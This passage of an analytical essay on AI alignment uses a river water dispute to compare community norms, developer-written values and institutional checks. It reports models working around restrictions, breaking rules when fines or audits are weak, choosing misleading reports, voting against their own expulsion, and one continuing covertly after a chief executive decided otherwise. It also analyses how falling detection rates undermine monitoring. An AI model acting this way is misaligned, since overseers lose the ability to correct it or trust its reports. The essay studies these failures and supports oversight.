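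On the river, this target works well inside each community. The assistant calculates an upper farmer's share from his land and a lower farmer's from his days of work. But each community is entitled to 600 units under its own norm, and the river has only 900. More context would help the assistant understand the dispute, but it wouldn't determine where to set the gate. Continual adaptation might even make things worse, since an assistant that learns from disapproval could give more water to whichever community complains more.

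Leibo and colleagues recognise that one group's norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They expect courts, legislatures and negotiation to manage such conflicts, and under polycentric governance a river authority might do so here. If such an authority exists and both communities accept it, the assistant can follow its ruling. Otherwise, the assistant can't work out what to do from the two communities' norms.

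The guardrails don't settle the matter either. Suppose the model's provider forbids it to help anyone harm other people, and the upper community asks it to keep the gate at 600. This takes 300 units of other people's water under the lower community's rule, but none under the upper community's. Whether the guardrail applies therefore depends on who is entitled to the water. The provider's engineers will have influenced the answer through their definition of harm, though they may never have heard of the river. Leibo and colleagues warn that people who try to encode neutral moral principles bring in assumptions from their own traditions, and this is also true of guardrails. They could reply that a few guardrails impose less on people than a complete set of values would.

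Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a community. If the heads of the upper households customise the assistant, it may follow norms that their wives and tenants had no part in making, like the rules of the forestry groups Agarwal studied. The problem also arises at the national level. *Positive Alignment* notes that Chinese law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values set by the Communist Party. A government could describe this as a community choosing its own norms, but anyone who disagrees needs a standard from outside those norms to explain why.

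### Standards that people negotiate

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers misdescribe how they already train chatbots. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and call this learning human preferences. But the people usually judge the answers against criteria such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not by which one they would personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system openly follow standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards.

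The main alternative Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider is to add up everyone's preferences and do whatever scores highest. On the river, the assistant would have to work out whether a dead orchard in one community is worse than a lost vegetable crop in the other. They doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for such comparisons, and think agreeing on standards would be far easier. They also point out that a system which optimises everybody's preferences would give immense power to whoever builds it.

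Their standards can cover results as well as procedures. A narrower target would contain only procedures, such as those a good mediator follows. *Positive Alignment* says such a mediator should be impartial and procedurally fair. The assistant would then give both communities the same gauge readings, hear each side before moving the gate, and refer the dispute to a panel with members from both. An upper farmer could accept these procedures and still think dividing water by work is absurd.

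These procedures tell the assistant how to handle the dispute, but somebody has to choose a temporary division of the water while the panel meets. If the gate stays at 600, where the upper community last set it, that community has little reason to hurry. An equal split would give each side 450, which neither side's rule supports.

The panel will also need some idea of what makes an agreement fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two possibilities. It may be enough that everybody gains compared with a fair starting point, or each person may be owed a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. They lean towards the second.

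The first depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose that without an agreement the communities would damage each other's canals and waste 100 units, leaving 800. The upper community controls the gate, so it would take 700 and leave the lower community 100. If they make peace and split the 100 units saved equally, they end up with 750 and 150. If they start from an equal division of the 800 instead, they end up with 450 each. The difference comes entirely from whether the upper community deserves anything for having the gate on its land. The lower community could reasonably reject the first division, but the upper community might also think it reasonable to reject any division that ignores land.

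Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two options when people can't agree. A system could follow the terms people would hypothetically agree to, but it would then have to choose a starting point itself. Or each side could run its own system, which does little harm when neither system much affects the other side. On the river, every unit one community gains is a unit the other can't use, so the communities would continue their quarrel through their two systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is dangerous in such cases, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimum standards to prevent the worst results.

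Even a procedure that both communities accept could fail for other reasons. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) compares an AI system to an employee or agent acting on other people's behalf. The system can go wrong because its objective is a poor stand-in for what they want, because they can't see or check what it is doing, or because they want different things. LaCroix argues that agreement on a fair process helps mainly with conflicts between people. If the assistant measures fairness by counting complaints, it has a poor objective however carefully the panel deliberated. If the only gauge is beside the gate, the lower community can't tell whether the assistant is keeping to the panel's decision. The Los Angeles pumpers avoided this problem because a watermaster measured and published how much water everyone took.

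The fishing village may not be a party to the procedure. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, regulate, use or profit from an AI system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects, and argues that the most serious misalignment arises when the two groups are separate. The two farming communities could hold a well-run hearing and still agree to use all 900 units. If the village had a seat and persuaded them to leave 150 units in the river, dividing the rest by land would give the farming communities 500 and 250 units instead of 600 and 300.

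Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include the village, since they want all relevant stakeholders to take part and don't want AI systems to impose unreasonable burdens on others. But somebody has to judge who is relevant before the negotiation begins, and the people already involved have a strong incentive to exclude the village.

### Values that a developer writes down

A developer can also state values and leave the model to work out what they require in each case. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such documents. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It plays a large part in their training, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. *Positive Alignment* describes the document as about eighty pages long and relying more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions.

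Anthropic shares several of Leibo and colleagues' concerns about disagreement. It wants people from many traditions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude, and wants Claude to help them on their own terms without erasing their differences. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must be fair and neutral when serving people on opposite sides. Where ethical traditions conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to give special weight to the parts of them that favour cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept.

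OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec rests on five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. Fairness is not one of the five. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. This is close to the division of labour that Leibo and colleagues propose, except that OpenAI starts from a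 list of values.

Such values settle some questions on the river. An honest assistant won't give the lower community a false gauge reading to please the upper one. An assistant that tries to minimise harm will protect drinking water before it irrigates onions. One that considers everybody affected will mention the fishing village, even if both farming communities would prefer not to discuss it. The communities' own norms wouldn't guarantee that the village was mentioned, and neither would a hearing between the two of them.

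But these values don't settle whether the assistant should divide the water by land or by work. Faithfulness to human intent doesn't help when two groups of users want opposite things and each sincerely believes it is asking for fairness. LaCroix argues that this is a general problem. People value conflicting things, so the more people a system serves, the less they have in common, and any value they all share will be too abstract to determine what the system should do. Detailed examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new ones because several considerations already support their answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

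A preference for compromise looks more promising, but an assistant that always chose the midpoint would reward people for making extreme demands. The midpoint between the two communities' rules is 450 units each. If the lower community adopted a new principle that would give it 800 units and leave the upper community 100, the upper community's share at the midpoint would fall from 450 to 350. To avoid rewarding such demands, the assistant would also have to judge which demands are reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI leave much of that judgement to their models, so the assistant's opinion of the two rules could decide how much each community harvests.

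The companies also decide which values to write down. *Positive Alignment*, whose writers include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, objects that a handful of scientists largely determine the values of the leading models. It describes two attempts to consult more people. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, had about 1,000 demographically representative participants draft principles for a model it developed with Anthropic. The resulting model was less biased on several measures and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of the Model Spec that they disagreed with, but it kept the final decision and rejected some proposals as too risky.

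*Positive Alignment* argues that developers can't avoid choosing values. It adopts Leibo and colleagues' four principles, but also suggests anchoring AI to values that recur across many cultures, such as physical safety and the ability to form relationships. It acknowledges that some cultures reject even these, or interpret them very differently, and concludes that the chosen values should at least not rule out liberty and pluralism. A community that wanted its assistant to keep members from reading about other religions would rightly see that requirement as taking sides. So even people who design for disagreement may need a value that some of the parties don't share.

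### Telling essential rules from arbitrary ones

A short list of essential procedures is useful only if somebody can tell which procedures are essential. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people usually can, because communities punish breaches of important and unimportant rules in much the same way. Their proposal has the same difficulty, since the company providing the model has to decide which norms are basic enough to be guardrails.

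They cite two studies of what researchers call silly rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, defines a silly rule as one with no discernible direct effect on anybody's welfare, and uses a model to show that such rules can still help a group. Suppose farmers on a canal must take off their hats when the water judge speaks. Water thefts may be rare, but every week somebody forgets to take off his hat. A farmer who sees the others scold him learns that his neighbours still enforce rules, and can be more confident that they would act against a thief. In the model, silly rules made a group's system of norms more robust, and helped it adapt when something shook people's confidence in it.

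Köster and colleagues tested a related idea in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They simulated a world in which artificial agents learned by trial and error to gather berries. One kind was poisonous, but its effects came so late that the agents found it hard to connect them with the berry. The researchers compared three versions of this world:

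- No taboo. The agents had to discover the poison for themselves.
- A taboo on the poisonous berry. Eating it marked an agent, and the others earned a reward for punishing marked agents.
- A taboo on the poisonous berry and on a harmless one.

The agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo, and they did even better overall when the harmless berry was taboo too. The pointless taboo gave them more practice at punishing, and agents learned to obey taboos only after others had learned to enforce them. The simulation doesn't show why anybody would begin to enforce a rule, because the researchers built in a reward for enforcement. The benefit it shows is also to agents that are still learning, and a community with centuries of practice may not need that help.

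An agent in the third world would get the same punishment for eating either berry, so it couldn't learn from punishment alone which one was dangerous. An assistant watching Valencia's water court would have a similar problem if farmers objected equally to moving the Thursday hearing to a Tuesday and to letting an officer judge his own canal's case. Their objections wouldn't show which rule protected them from bias.

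One can find out whether a rule is essential or arbitrary by comparing communities, asking people what the rule is for, or seeing what happens when it lapses. Ostrom derived eight design principles from hundreds of local rules by comparing communities. So Leibo and colleagues are too pessimistic if they mean that nobody can tell essential rules from arbitrary ones. Their doubt does apply to a system that knows only what the people around it approve of. This is a weakness in their third principle, under which the system learns what is appropriate from that kind of feedback.

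The silly-rules research suggests that a community might need some arbitrary rules without needing any particular one. Suppose an assistant decided that only an impartial hearing mattered and moved the water court online, with hearings whenever the parties were free. The rulings might be just as fair, but farmers would no longer see one another keeping the rules every Thursday. Within a community, it would be safer for the assistant to follow all of that community's procedures, including those that look pointless, unless they do serious harm. A short list is more suitable between the two communities, because they have no common custom to damage. The people who write the list would base it on evidence from many places and should expect to revise it.

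### What the objection would change

If the objection from the commons is sound, Leibo and colleagues can no longer cite Ostrom's villages as evidence that people can live together without sharing any values. That weakens the case for an AI system that only reproduces each community's norms. The upper and lower communities might each run their canal well because their own members value fair dealing, while nothing comparable connects the two communities.

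However, the objection supports at most a short list of procedural values. It doesn't restore "human values" as a target, because the norms that Törbel's villagers shared aren't evidence that all of humanity would make the same choice between land and work, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would require.

Some items on the objector's list don't make sense as instructions to an assistant. Trust is largely an expectation about what other people will do, so the assistant can't follow it, but it can give the communities reason to trust each other by publishing accurate readings. Reciprocity is mainly a norm for the communities. If the assistant cut off the lower community's water because its farmers had missed a week's work, it would be acting as judge and enforcer when its job was to carry out the panel's decisions. Fair process is the best fit for an assistant that serves both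 sides. Honest measurement should be added to the list, because the Los Angeles agreements depended on figures that everyone could see.

Even this list is too short for the river case. Procedures alone don't give the fishing village a hearing, keep drinking water flowing while the panel argues, or decide whether controlling the gate should earn the upper community a larger share. The assistant also needs at least two values about results: nobody should lose the water they need to live on, and people burdened by a decision should have some say in it. These values are minimal enough for both communities to accept for different reasons, though the upper community may still object when they leave it with less water. Leibo and colleagues could include them among the guardrails without giving up their argument against a single human ethics, if they admitted that guardrails contain values.

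How much more to add depends on whom the system serves. LaCroix argues that alignment gets harder as a model becomes more general and affects more kinds of people. An assistant built for one river can follow a detailed agreement its users negotiated, down to the hours when the gate opens. A model that serves a billion people can't, so its developer has more reason to keep the common list short and let local agreements supply the rest. The developer should also publish the list and give people outside the company a way to challenge it. Hawthorne lost its challenge to the West Basin settlement, but it could bring the case before a judge who didn't work for the other pumpers.

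## Whether an AI system must value the procedures it follows

Suppose the two communities on the river agree on a few procedures, and the developer builds the assistant to follow them. The assistant publishes honest gauge readings, hears both sides and sets the gate where the panel tells it to. It might do this because it values fair process or, like the calculating farmer, only because breaking the procedures would bring trouble. On most days the communities couldn't tell which reason it had.

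We can ask whether an AI system values the procedures it follows or follows them only to avoid penalties, even if we don't know whether it can feel guilt. For a machine, the internal part of Crawford and Ostrom's norm payoff can stand for whatever makes the system give up a gain when it expects no penalty.

### When prudence is enough

The commons suggest five conditions under which people who care nothing for a rule will still keep it:

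1. Repeated dealings. Families on a canal will need their neighbours' cooperation again next year.
2. A good chance of being seen. The next farmer in line is often standing at the canal.
3. Penalties that hurt. Many Philippine irrigators could lose their land for breaking the rules.
4. Dependence on others. No farmer could rebuild the river dam alone.
5. No party strong enough to ignore the rest. Even Pasadena, by far the largest pumper in its basin, had to go to court to get the others to cut back.

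A farmer uses the same canal year after year, but a copy of an AI model may last only as long as its task, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a copy's only goal is to complete its task, it has no future dealings to protect. But if its goals include what happens to all the copies, it has more at stake than a farmer does, because a developer who catches one copy breaking the rules can retrain or withdraw them all. So whether an AI system has repeated dealings to protect depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

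Copying an AI system can make its cheating easier to catch. Copies that reason alike will tend to cheat alike, and if 300 of them each break a rule once, with a 1 percent chance of detection each time, the chance of catching at least one is about 95 percent. This helps against petty cheating but does little against a system that behaves well until it gets one opportunity worth taking.

A computer can record an AI assistant's actions more completely than any water guard could, but an assistant that cheats may act so fast that the water is gone before people read the record. A second AI system could read it immediately, but people would then need a reason to trust that system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

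A fine does not deter a system that has no use for money. Its developer can retrain it, limit its access or shut it down, but these penalties deter it only if they would interfere with something it is pursuing. Their severity is also limited, since a developer can do little worse to a system than shut it down permanently.

Dependence on people is probably the condition that AI systems best meet at present. They need people to supply electricity and chips, and the river assistant can't dig a canal. They would depend on people less if they took over much of that work. The communities might also come to rely on the assistant so heavily that switching it off would do them too much harm. A system that could evade its monitors and do without its users would be like Przeworski's party that is certain to win a rebellion.

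### How compliance fails as detection falls

A system that follows a rule only out of prudence will keep it when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose breaking the rule would gain the system 2 units and getting caught would cost it 8. It keeps the rule as long as the chance of detection is above one quarter. An internal commitment adds to the left-hand side:

chance of detection × penalty + commitment > gain from breaking the rule

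| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | No commitment | Commitment worth 1.5 | Commitment worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| 20% | 1.6 | Breaks it | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| 5% | 0.4 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps the rule |
| 0% | 0 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps the rule |

A commitment worth 1.5 units lets the monitors be much less vigilant, and one worth 2.5 makes them unnecessary. But a more capable system may find opportunities worth 20 units, and then neither commitment is enough. A system would be safe against any temptation only if it were like the people Ostrom described who hold a norm so strongly that they often don't consider the forbidden act.

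Monitors who catch few breaches can try to compensate with harsher penalties. At 5 percent detection, the penalty in this example would have to exceed 40 units. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows why harsher penalties are a poor substitute for better detection. In its model, behaviour depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, so many combinations deter equally well. Detection takes resources, but the harm to anyone wrongly accused grows faster than the penalty. On the river, the communities might have to shut down the assistant over one suspicious reading that a faulty gauge could have caused.

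Deterrence can also fail because checks stop happening. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is able to carry out audits. After enough missed audits, the firm expects so few future ones that it gains by breaking the rules, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible. An audit that finds nothing wrong can interrupt this decline, because it shows that somebody is still checking. The river communities should therefore inspect the gate regularly and visibly, even in years when they expect to find nothing.

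### What models do when a rule has a price

Okamoto, Erol and Erol came close to testing the inequality on real models in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026). They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, under a regulation requiring large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some versions of the instructions mentioned a fine. Breaking the rule still paid if the fine was $2,400 and an audit was "unlikely", but not if the fine was $7,200 and an audit was "likely".

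When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it 34 percent of the time under the weak fine and every time under the strong one. That fits the inequality, but the model also obeyed every time when nobody mentioned a fine, and a prudent system has less reason to obey with no fine than with a small one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of permission to be late.

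GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash seemed more principled, but urgency could still lead them to disobey. They obeyed the requirement every time with no fine or a weak one, and nearly as reliably when the instructions only said that the regulation existed. But when the user added that the purchase was urgent, under this softer wording and the weak fine, GPT-OSS-120B obeyed only 9 percent of the time and Qwen never did.

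The company would have paid the fine and kept the savings, so these models were calculating for its benefit, not their own. An AI system therefore doesn't need selfish aims to weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain. An assistant might take the lower community's water out of loyalty to the upper community.

Models don't always find such opportunities. In an experiment in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose among truthful and misleading reports. When told each report's expected reward, they overwhelmingly chose the report with the highest one, which left things out under one audit rule and told the truth under another. They followed the incentives much less closely when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule. Good behaviour under a weak audit may therefore show only that the model hasn't worked out how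 to exploit the audit.

*Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) tested what happens when a prompt supplies something like a norm payoff. Three models played a one-off game in which both players gain $3 if at least one of them does a job costing $1.50. Each player does best if the other does the job, but doing it alone is better than nobody doing it. The prompt said what share of the wider community believed in doing the job. As that share rose, the models generally did the job less often, apparently because they took other people's good norms to mean that it was safe to shirk.

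The pattern reversed when the prompt added that the user cared about fitting in with the community and about acting consistently with stated beliefs. But the models were following a description of the user's concerns, so the result doesn't show that they had acquired any of their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same addition produced steady cooperation only if the models did not have to state a belief in public. Models that had to state one still defected, although they endorsed cooperation more often as more of the community favoured it.

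### Language models sharing a commons

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of AI agents could manage a commons. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each month, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. One other version uses pasture instead of fish, and another uses clean river water.

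Most of the fifteen models Piatti and colleagues tested never sustained a resource for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3 percent of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same made the resource last significantly longer. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't foresee the long-term effects of their catches. Such models can't be prudent, so their failures don't show whether prudence would have been enough to sustain the resource. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents, the resource's survival rate fell to 33.3 percent, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

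GovSim had no formal penalties. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added them to a game about contributing to a shared fund. In each of fifteen rounds, seven copies of a model chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. Each copy then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B nearly always joined the group with penalties and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in a similar experiment. Copies of o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, mostly avoided that group and contributed 5.4.

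One o1-mini agent explained that with "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation", contributing nothing would earn it the most. This was true for that round, but the agent could have joined the group that had such a mechanism. A self-governed commons needs enough members who are willing to set up penalties as well as accept them. The models also mostly used rewards, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded.

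*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that, under the same institutions, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents lasted longer when instructed to be altruistic than when instructed to be selfish. As in Klingborg and colleagues' experiment, however, the motives came from the prompt.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the power to make binding laws for a lake like GovSim's. The agents wrote each law as a short computer program, saw a preview of its effects and voted on it. If it passed, the simulation enforced it in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel a member. For each case, the table gives the percentage of 40 runs in which the group lasted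 twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for all five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, if they save early | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for all five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons. In the worst shortage, the group had to lose a member or draw on savings. Agents often proposed expelling someone and then voted against it. In a separate test, the same expulsion law passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the victim and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come later. Giving groups a reserve at the start raised their survival rate to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members.

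Agents were also poor judges in their own cases. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for 85 percent of the expulsion bills it had proposed when the preview named another agent, but for only 3 percent when it named Qwen itself. Valencia's water court avoids this problem by excluding the officer whose canal is in dispute. But the models' attachment to their own survival was weak. Changing one sentence in the prompt could raise their support for their own expulsion from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. If a commitment to fair process were as easy to change, a persuasive user would soon be able to change it.

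All the agents in GovSim had equal rights, so it could not test what happens when one party is strong enough to ignore the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tests this with a new simulation in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool.

### Telling a valued norm from one that a model merely follows

None of these experiments shows whether an agent values a norm or only follows it. In GovSim, and in the similar fishery described in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can see what the others caught in the previous round. The experiments therefore don't test what an agent does when it can take more than its share unseen, as a farmer alone at a sluice at night can.

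*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) separates a norm from the behaviour it produces. Twelve agents played a contribution game for twenty rounds in groups of four. After each round, each agent privately reported how much it thought people typically contributed and how much it thought was socially acceptable. Agents that had given less than they considered acceptable tended to give more in the next round, although this did not hold for GPT-4o-mini, one of the four small models tested. This suggests the agents were doing more than copying one another. But it does not show that they valued the norm, because a farmer concerned about his reputation also adjusts to what his neighbours find acceptable.

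Asking agents about their expectations also changed the behavior to be explained. All four models contributed more when the researchers asked than when they didn't, and agents saw their earlier reports in later rounds.

Okamoto and colleagues' experiment separates models that respond to fines from models that don't. But in the version without a fine, the models were never told that nobody would check, so compliance is not clear evidence of a value. *PAVE* (2026) points out another gap. None of the simulations it reviews examines whether compliance recovers after the researchers withdraw enforcement partway through.

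A better experiment would withdraw enforcement, announce the last round and offer the agent a gain that nobody else could detect. Researchers could also rerun the same moment thousands of times, changing only the chance of detection, which is impossible with a farmer. Under these tests, a prudent system's compliance should collapse at some point, as in the table of commitments, while a committed system's should stay level, at least until the gain becomes too large.

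However, a capable model may correctly suspect that a promise of secrecy is part of a test. It might then behave well in the experiment out of prudence, but badly on the river. Okamoto and colleagues put their models in an ordinary-looking workplace chat to reduce this problem. The better a model is at recognising tests, the less we can learn from its good behaviour in them, and such a model is also more likely to outmatch its monitors.

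### The case for relying on institutions

Leibo and colleagues would put less effort into finding out what any single system values. They expect some people and some AI systems to seek power, and think it may be impossible to remove that drive from each of them. They also assume that developers will never fully capture what people want in the objectives they write. They think the main danger is that one agent, or a close coalition, gains enough power to destabilise everything else. They would therefore divide authority among several centres and strengthen monitoring and penalties, so that no agent or coalition can dominate.

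Relying on institutions rather than an AI system's values has strong advantages. People can inspect an institution more easily than a motive. Institutions also protect against human owners, whereas a perfectly loyal assistant would help the upper community take the whole river. And some institutions keep working with imperfect information. The audit experiment included a calculation that assumed every report would be the one with the highest payoff. Under that assumption, a minimum 10 percent chance of an audit, whatever the report contained, was enough to make 98.4 percent of reports truthful.

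*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies a reputation system for AI sellers in an online market. Honest sellers get some false complaints, so the system penalises a seller only when complaints exceed that background rate by a set margin. A clever liar can therefore lie just often enough to stay under the limit. The share of lies he can hide is

margin × false complaint rate ÷ (detection rate − false complaint rate)

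When the detection rate fell to 30 percent, the harm such a liar could do rose from 0.023 to 0.088 on the study's scale, so the system got worse but did not collapse. But as the detection rate falls towards the false complaint rate, the denominator of the fraction approaches zero, and nothing limits how much the liar can lie. Institutions can cope with an AI system that hides its breaches somewhat better than monitors can detect them, but not with one whose breaches look the same as honest work.

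Leibo and colleagues consider what would happen if AI became powerful enough to manipulate or ignore people's feedback. They answer that people should design decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when somebody tries to manipulate them. This answer gives a goal for such mechanisms but no method for building them.

Copying also makes power harder to divide. Suppose the two communities, the panel and the watermaster all use assistants built on the same model. The same motives would then lie behind the advice all four receive, and a flaw in one assistant would probably be in all of them. To divide authority in practice, the communities would need to use models from different developers or put people in some of the posts.

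Good institutions reduce the commitment needed to manage a river, but they don't eliminate it. Someone still has to run them conscientiously, as was true of the Ethiopian grazing bans. If AI systems do the monitoring because people are too slow, some of those systems will have to report breaches even when nobody is checking on them.

### When commitment goes too far

A system can also be too attached to a procedure. Suppose that after a long drought both communities vote to replace the panel with an elected river authority. An assistant that valued the panel for its own sake might keep obeying it. In Alicante, such an assistant might have defended the rule that denied small farmers a vote. People often soften bad rules by not enforcing them. For example, Japanese inspectors kept quiet about theft during the depression, when a strict assistant would have reported the whole village.

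The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a research scenario that shows the risk. Claude played a company's internal assistant, instructed to be honest and to do the right thing even when it was hard. It found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a new model and raised them with staff, then with a fictional chief executive, who said he had seen the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude told him it respected his decision but kept working behind the scenes. Anthropic has described other cases in which models pursued their own motivations against a user's instructions, for example by trying to shape an evaluation.

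One remedy is to commit the assistant to the accepted way of changing procedures as well as to the procedures themselves. Like Hawthorne in West Basin, an assistant could object to a ruling it thinks unfair and still carry it out openly. This remedy doesn't cover every case. If the upper community abolished the panel without consulting the lower one, the assistant would have to judge whether the change was legitimate, and a commitment to hearing both sides would lead it to conclude that the change was not.

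The assistant doesn't need to value every procedure on the river. If it doesn't particularly care about holding hearings on Thursdays, the farmers will notice when it skips one and can complain. They can't notice a false gauge reading, an altered log or a secret effort to avoid correction, because each lowers the chance of detection, on which all the other penalties depend. Prudence is least reliable in these cases, so the assistant most needs to value, for their own sake, honest measurement, leaving the records alone and accepting correction.
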